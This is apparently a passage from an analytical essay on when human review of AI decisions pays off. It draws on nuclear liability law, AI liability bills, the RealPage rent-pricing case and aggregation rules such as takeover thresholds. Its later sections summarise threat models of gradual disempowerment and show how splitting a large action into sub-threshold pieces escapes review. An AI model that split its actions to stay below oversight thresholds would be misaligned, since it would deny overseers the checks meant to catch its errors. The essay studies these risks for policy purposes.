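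In return, owners accept responsibility for all the damage up to the limit, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences. Victims therefore don't have to prove negligence, whereas Elaine Herzberg's family might have had to prove it against Uber. The largest payout so far followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, says that adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003.

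In a $16.3 billion accident at a plant with one reactor, the owner would contribute only $165.9 million to the pool, about 1% of the total and the same amount as for each reactor that had run safely. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, review would save the owner about $166,000 a year in liability. The owner would also lose its reactor. If that were worth $5 billion, the saving would rise to a little over $5 million, still far less than $20 million. Pooling does give owners a reason to care how others run their plants, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

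### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the cap lets the industry avoid the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. According to a 2002 article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's magazine, the act was among the implicit subsidies that had brought the nuclear sector tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars over the decades.

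In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated a much smaller subsidy, probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new reactor. It defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the limit, then about $10 billion. But a small subsidy doesn't show that the cap has little effect on safety. The premium for the worst accidents is low because they are so unlikely, and that is partly because regulators require expensive precautions that the cap gives owners less reason to take.

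The judgment-proof problem gives supporters a better argument. Without the act, a utility would be liable for all the damage but could pay only what it had, which could be much less than $16.3 billion. The act probably increases the amount victims can collect, even as it reduces the share paid by whoever caused the accident. Price-Anderson is therefore much better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. ERISA's limits on damages, by contrast, neither compensate patients whose insurers wrongly refuse to pay nor deter insurers from refusing.

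### Why the operators stayed

Reactor licences required owners to keep crews watching their reactors. If liability had been the only reason to pay those crews, owners would have had a strong incentive to cut them. Until 1983 the rules called for one licensed operator at the controls and a more senior one on site or on call. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) explains that the commission then set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift, in response to Three Mile Island.

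Operators had contributed to that accident by misreading the state of the plant and reducing the flow from emergency pumps that had started automatically to cool the reactor. Regulators responded by asking for more and better-trained people, although they could have concluded that people should have less control.

The commission took even brief lapses seriously. In November 1994, both reactor operators on shift at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina left the control room while the reactor was running, leaving a senior operator with three trainees. One trainee realised that nobody licensed was supervising him, and the senior operator called a colleague back. The control room was below its minimum staffing for about four minutes. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) reported the incident.

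This is good evidence that a staffing rule can keep people in place even when the law limits what an accident costs the company. It is weaker evidence about what owners would have done without the rule, since they also had a valuable plant to protect. A count of licensed staff also doesn't measure how attentive they are. Automatic systems can shut a reactor down without the control room operators' approval, so the operators aren't strictly reviewers.

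### Smaller reactors, smaller crews

A crew costs roughly the same whether the reactor is large or small, so the pressure to cut staff grows as reactors shrink. The NRC's standard for conventional plants assumes five rotating shifts. If an operator costs $200,000 a year, filling one post around the clock costs $1 million a year. That adds about 13 cents per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, and about $25 for a 5-megawatt microreactor running as often.

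The rules have begun to loosen. Since 29 April 2026, developers have been able to choose a new licensing route called Part 53, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. Applicants can propose their own minimum crew instead of accepting a fixed number. They must support the proposal with studies of how people would perform in the plant, and the commission must approve it. According to the commission's guidance, the old numbers were written for large reactors and could require too many operators or too few.

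The largest change applies to plants designed to keep an accident under control without human action. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these plants can use "generally licensed" operators instead of operators the commission licenses individually. The federal regulation *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR) still requires enough of these operators to monitor the reactor continually. They must also be able to shut it down immediately from wherever they are, which need not be a traditional control room.

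eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* lets an automated system replace the supervising operator when a plant adjusts its output to follow demand, provided the system can refuse any change that would threaten safety.

Another proposal, Part 57, covers microreactors and other designs whose accidents should do little harm. The commission published it on 1 May 2026 and took comments until 15 June, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). It would permit remote and autonomous operation, and Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. That arrangement would have the same weakness as a robotaxi company's remote assistance, because a storm or a cyberattack could affect many reactors at once.

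These changes are consistent with the stakes argument, since a smaller possible loss justifies less review. They also resemble EASA's approach to airline crews, because the applicant has to show that the design makes up for the missing person. The NRC has applied that standard before, when it agreed that the developer NuScale could operate without a dedicated technical adviser on each shift. It did so after reviewing a staffing test, an analysis of the operators' tasks and a design that relied less on operator actions.

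The smallest reactors have the lowest liability limits. A reactor below 100 megawatts stays out of the insurance pool that larger reactors share. Its owner needs at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the federal government pays claims above the required cover until the total reaches $560 million, where liability ends. The limit has no effect if the worst accident would cost less than that. But if the safety analysis is wrong, the plant may have no operator on site and an owner with little to lose.

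### Making AI companies bear the cost

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to the bottom stop once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their safety practices. Their options include standards and inspections, liability, and labels or certificates that help buyers judge safety. The nuclear example suggests that these are not fully interchangeable. Staffing rules kept operators in the control room without making owners pay for accident damage. Liability can give a firm a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, but only up to the amount the firm can pay.

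AI companies differ enormously in how much they could pay in damages. Alphabet could pay a $1 billion judgment, but a start-up like Doctronic almost certainly couldn't. For a small company that makes dangerous decisions, a rule requiring review or insurance is likely to do more than the threat of a lawsuit. Even the largest developers couldn't pay for a disaster costing several trillion dollars.

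Narayanan and Kapoor also use nuclear power to argue that countries won't race to adopt unsafe AI. They say countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants because the harm from an accident falls mainly on the country that allowed it. Price-Anderson complicates this argument, because Congress wanted a nuclear industry enough to leave the public with part of the risk, and a government could do the same for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that policymakers in a great-power conflict might accept such harm at home, but saw no sign of it in April 2025.

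Catalini and colleagues also want liability rules that make firms pay for rare, very large losses. They expect a market in what they call "Liability-as-a-Service", in which companies with enough capital guarantee the results of AI systems and charge for taking on the risk. Like Shavell's insurer, such a company would have to find a way to see how carefully its customers work. The paper recommends investing in monitoring tools, which would help with that.

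Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. In June, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes that licensed professionals make with their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. In September, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the developer of a defective one. Congress had passed neither bill by the end of the year.

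The RISE Act would leave the cost of a mistake with the doctor or lawyer who can check the AI's work, which gives them a good reason to review it. But the developer, which has the most control over the error rate, would have less reason to reduce it, and a doctor with seconds for each case can't review much more carefully, even with that incentive. The AI LEAD Act would put more of the cost on the developer, but it wouldn't by itself make a hospital keep its reviewers.

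The European Union is widening liability, though less than it once planned. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability. A revised product liability directive explicitly covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and it no longer lets member states cap a producer's total liability for identical defects.

Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses, available from January 2026, that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised.

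By Shavell's reasoning, an insurance exclusion can make a wealthy firm more careful, because the firm will pay for its own mistakes. A firm with few assets gains no such incentive, and its victims lose the insurer who might have paid them. Ordinary American insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Price-Anderson provides other cover for those, while Verisk's clauses came with no substitute.

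## Large outcomes assembled from small decisions

Even a firm that pays for every mistake in full will review only the decisions where an error would cost more than its threshold for review. Critics object that power over a market, a company or a government can build up through thousands of decisions that are each too small to review, so people could examine every high-stakes decision and still lose control of the result.

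### Where the objection comes from

In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) described how individual travel choices led Ithaca, New York, to lose its passenger trains. Travellers usually found it easier to drive or fly, so the railway sold too few tickets and ended the service. The train had been the only reliable way in and out in bad weather, but nobody had asked the townspeople whether they wanted to lose it. Kahn concluded that a hundred people who each choose an option might have voted against the combined result. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), he blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which consumers make their choices.

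In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects something similar from machine learning, which is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crime without preventing any. People would correct such measures until the system became too complex for them to understand. Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He also suggests that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of a catastrophe. This weakens the stakes argument, which relies on people learning from serious mistakes.

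*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a sudden takeover by a powerful AI from an "accumulative" path to disaster. On that path, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until an event they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse, so careful review of the last decision would come too late to prevent it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if no AI system tried to take it. It says economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Firms that keep strict human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, and each decision to replace a person with a machine could make sense for whoever made it. Once institutions no longer needed people, they would have less reason to serve them. The paper says nobody has a concrete,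 plausible plan to stop this.

These arguments are about the future, and none estimates how likely the outcome is. But the stakes argument depends on comparing the cost of an error in one decision with the cost of reviewing that decision. If this comparison can fail in a simple case, it can fail in a complicated one.

### A million dollars in a thousand pieces

Suppose an AI agent has to spend $1 million. With the usual $10 review, 1% error rate and 80% catch rate, the review threshold is $1,250, so a firm should review a single $1 million decision. If the agent instead spends the money in 1,000 actions of $1,000, each is below the threshold, so the firm reviews none of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software often carries out large tasks in small steps.

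If each action goes wrong independently and the losses simply add up, the firm is right. It can expect about ten bad actions, which would cost $10,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would also cost $10,000 but prevent only $8,000 of losses. The losses are also fairly predictable, and would exceed $20,000 in fewer than one in 500 such tasks.

Now suppose the errors share a cause, such as a misread instruction, so that there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 actions are wrong and a 99% chance that none is. Considered separately, each review still saves $8 on average and costs $10. But a reviewer who finds the fault in the first action can stop the other 999, so that one review saves $8,000 on average. Robodebt's averaging of annual income was a shared cause of this kind, as was the software flaw that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses.

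One early check isn't always enough, because the fault may appear later or the reviewer may rely on the same mistaken assumption as the machine, like the Michigan staff who worked from the same averaged wages as the computer.

The simple rule also fails when the whole is worth more than its parts. Suppose the 1,000 actions are share purchases in a company worth just under $2 million. After 999 purchases the buyer still has a minority stake, and the last one gives it a majority and the power to replace the directors. If abuse of that power could cost the other shareholders $500,000, the last purchase has about 500 times the error cost of the one before it. A reviewer who sees only a $1,000 order can't tell the two purchases apart.

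Measurements of single actions have the same limitation. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' tool calls were irreversible, but it rated each call separately, so the estimate could miss a series of reversible steps whose combined result cannot be undone.

### Rents recommended by software

A dispute over American rents shows how small decisions can add up across a whole market. RealPage sells software that recommends what landlords should charge for each apartment. Tenants and governments accused it of helping landlords keep rents high instead of competing. RealPage has admitted no wrongdoing.

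According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of the company's products collected confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, from the systems landlords use to run their buildings. Models trained on such data predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment and how likely a current tenant was to renew. The software then combined these predictions with information about competing buildings to recommend rents.

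Rules called guardrails could override the result, and the government alleged that they tended to push rents up. The software wouldn't recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy.

Landlords could reject RealPage's price recommendations, but the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), a submission from an advocacy group, notes that RealPage made this difficult and time-consuming and encouraged landlords to turn on "auto-accept", which delegated the decision to the software by putting its prices into effect automatically. According to the government's amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), RealPage also had pricing advisers act as a "check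 and balance" on property managers, who could have overruled the software, so that more of them would accept its recommendations.

More careful managers might not have helped tenants. Suppose a landlord rents out 100 apartments at $1,500 a month and the software recommends a 5% increase. If nearby buildings keep their rents the same, eight tenants leave and monthly income falls from $150,000 to $144,900. If the other buildings raise their rents too, tenants have fewer places to go, so only two leave and income rises to $154,350. A manager reviewing the recommendation would ask whether it was good for the building, and it would be if the other landlords were following similar advice. The harm comes from many buildings raising rents together, which a manager can't see by examining one apartment.

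### The antitrust case

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The government accused RealPage and six landlords of agreeing to share confidential information, and RealPage and its customers of agreeing to align their prices. It did not claim the landlords had met to fix a particular rent. Each had signed its own contract with RealPage, but the government said they knew the software would move their rents together.

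The Justice Department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, putting its share at about 80%, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. The share of apartments priced with RealPage was much smaller. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

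Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through pricing software added an average of about $25 a month to rents in the buildings that used it. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe.

A tenant overpaying by $70 a month would lose $840 over a one-year lease. That is below the $1,250 threshold, so a rule applied to one lease at a time would never trigger a review, even though the overpayments totaled billions of dollars.

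RealPage called the allegations "baseless" and its products "legally compliant". In the company's favour, landlords were free to reject its advice, and better predictions can lower rents as well as raise them. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with the software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak. If a landlord had used the software with only its own data and public information, it would be much harder to call the result a conspiracy.

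### What the settlement changed

The federal settlement takes roughly that approach. A judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage pays no damages. With narrow exceptions, its software may no longer use other landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The company may still train its models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. Its existing models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, and any future models trained on confidential data can't distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.

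Other terms affect how landlords accept recommendations. RealPage must not hinder landlords from overriding a price or reward them for accepting it, and each landlord must choose its own auto-accept settings. If the software can go above its price ceiling by some percentage, it must also be able to go below its floor by the same percentage. A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for three years, which can be extended by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years but can end after four.

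These terms address the shared cause and make it easier for a landlord to disagree with the software's advice. They don't require anyone to review a rent, and they don't limit the share of a city's apartments that one company's software may price. If many landlords accept advice from similar models, their rents could still move together, though the software would have much less information about their competitors.

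Tenants also sued landlords for damages. On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements in which 41 property companies, which deny wrongdoing, will pay $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. The class covers tenants who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the settlement's official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The payment is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers thought tenants had lost in 2023 alone. The case against RealPage and the remaining defendants continues, and they risk paying much more because tenants who win at trial can recover three times their losses.

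### Rules that count the total

One answer to the objection is that institutions already use aggregation rules, which trigger review based on the running total of many small actions rather than on each one.

In Britain, an investor whose holding reaches 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares, however small the last purchase was, for at least the highest price it paid in the previous 12 months. Regulators chose a line below 50% because many shareholders don't vote, and if only 55% of votes are cast, someone with 30% has a majority. The rule also adds together the holdings of investors who cooperate. The other shareholders can then decide whether to sell, knowing that control is changing hands, whereas Kahn's travellers had no comparable choice about their railway.

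Banks apply a smaller version of this to contactless cards. European rules let customers make small payments without a PIN, but the bank must ask for one after either five payments or a total of €150, depending on which limit it uses. A PIN only confirms who is paying, so this isn't full review, but it interrupts a thief who makes only small purchases. Claude Code's auto mode similarly hands approvals back to the user after 20 blocked actions.

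In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "circuit breakers" that followed the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Many people think automated trading contributed. Under the current market-wide rules, exchanges stop trading if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The index already reflects the combined effect of the trades, so exchanges don't have to add them up or work out who caused the fall.

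Someone could periodically check the running total for the agent with $1 million to spend. Suppose each check has an 80% chance of finding a shared fault and costs $100, because the reviewer has to look at the pattern of spending. As before, there is a 1% chance that such a fault makes every action wrong.

| Someone checks after every | Number of checks | Cost of checks | Average loss from a shared fault | Total |
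|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $250,000 | 3 | $300 | $3,120 | $3,420 |
| $100,000 | 9 | $900 | $1,250 | $2,150 |
| $50,000 | 19 | $1,900 | $625 | $2,525 |
| $10,000 | 99 | $9,900 | $125 | $10,025 |

The best interval between checks is around $90,000, and checking every $10,000 is no better than not checking at all. The stakes argument can therefore still hold when a decision is split, if one organisation controls all the pieces and bears the loss. Such an organisation would save money by paying for about ten checks, even if no law required them, but it has to notice that the pieces belong together.

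### Defences further downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen existing problems such as inequality, concentrated power, lost trust and democratic backsliding. If AI is a normal technology, they consider the risk of such accumulated harm more important than the risk of a machine takeover. They disagree with Kasirzadeh partly about severity, because they think these harms are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They also say her account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while they are concerned with the ordinary course of capitalism.

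They don't expect review of individual decisions to prevent these harms. On misuse, they point out that a fraudulent email campaign can consist of individually harmless tasks, so an AI system that judges each request separately cannot recognise the fraud. They would put the main defences where the harm arrives, such as filters on incoming email. For harms that spread through society, they want policies that make institutions more resilient and keep power and resources from becoming too concentrated.

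Antitrust law worked as a downstream defence against RealPage. Courts could consider the whole arrangement, even though no single rent was remarkable, and lawyers had a reason to bring a case for millions of tenants who had each lost too little to sue alone. But it was slow. Tenants first sued in 2022, and by the time the federal settlement took effect, the earliest rents in the class action were more than seven years old. Families that had moved away because they couldn't afford the rent won't get their old homes back.

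In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out the opposition from society that would slow it down. The RealPage case supports him to some extent. Tenants sued, prosecutors joined them, and San Francisco and New York State banned this kind of rent-setting software.

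Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and as governments come to depend on taxing AI rather than workers. American tenants could still vote, sue and take their business elsewhere, so their success doesn't show what would happen to people who had lost those powers.

### Totals that nobody keeps

Aggregation rules work best when the parties agree on what to count, someone has a complete record, and a law or contract specifies what happens when the total reaches the limit.

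| Total | Who has the record | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|
| One investor's votes in a British company | The company and its regulators | 30% |
| Contactless payments since the last PIN | The bank that issued the card | Five payments or €150 |
| Fall in American share prices in a day | The exchanges | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Apartments in a city that one company's software prices | The software company | None |
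| People's influence over the economy and government | Nobody | None |

RealPage's customers fell between the first rule and the last. Each landlord could add up its own rents, but that total would not have revealed a citywide problem. RealPage, which sold the recommendations, could see the combined data. Its settlement gives the monitor and the government access to its records, which makes a fuller count possible for a few years.

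AI developers may be in a similar position, because one model can serve thousands of organisations that know nothing about one another. A flaw in that model could cause errors in all of them. But Anthropic had no reliable way to link one request from an API customer to the next, even for research. A developer that could link them would know a lot about its customers' business, and many customers would reasonably refuse to allow that. It would also be unfair to treat independent customers like investors who buy a company together, since they may have agreed on nothing except which product to use.

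For the largest outcomes, it is hard to decide what to measure. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on harms crossing critical thresholds, but she leaves the values of those thresholds to other work. Christiano's scenario is a bigger problem for any rule based on thresholds, because the available measures would keep improving while people lost control.

One possible measure is the share of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60% in the United States for more than a century, which is some evidence that the economic part of their scenario had not yet begun when they wrote. But they also describe a future in which the share falls towards zero while people remain rich through investments or government payments. Some would call that a loss of control and others would welcome it, so a fall to 50% might lead to disagreement but no review.
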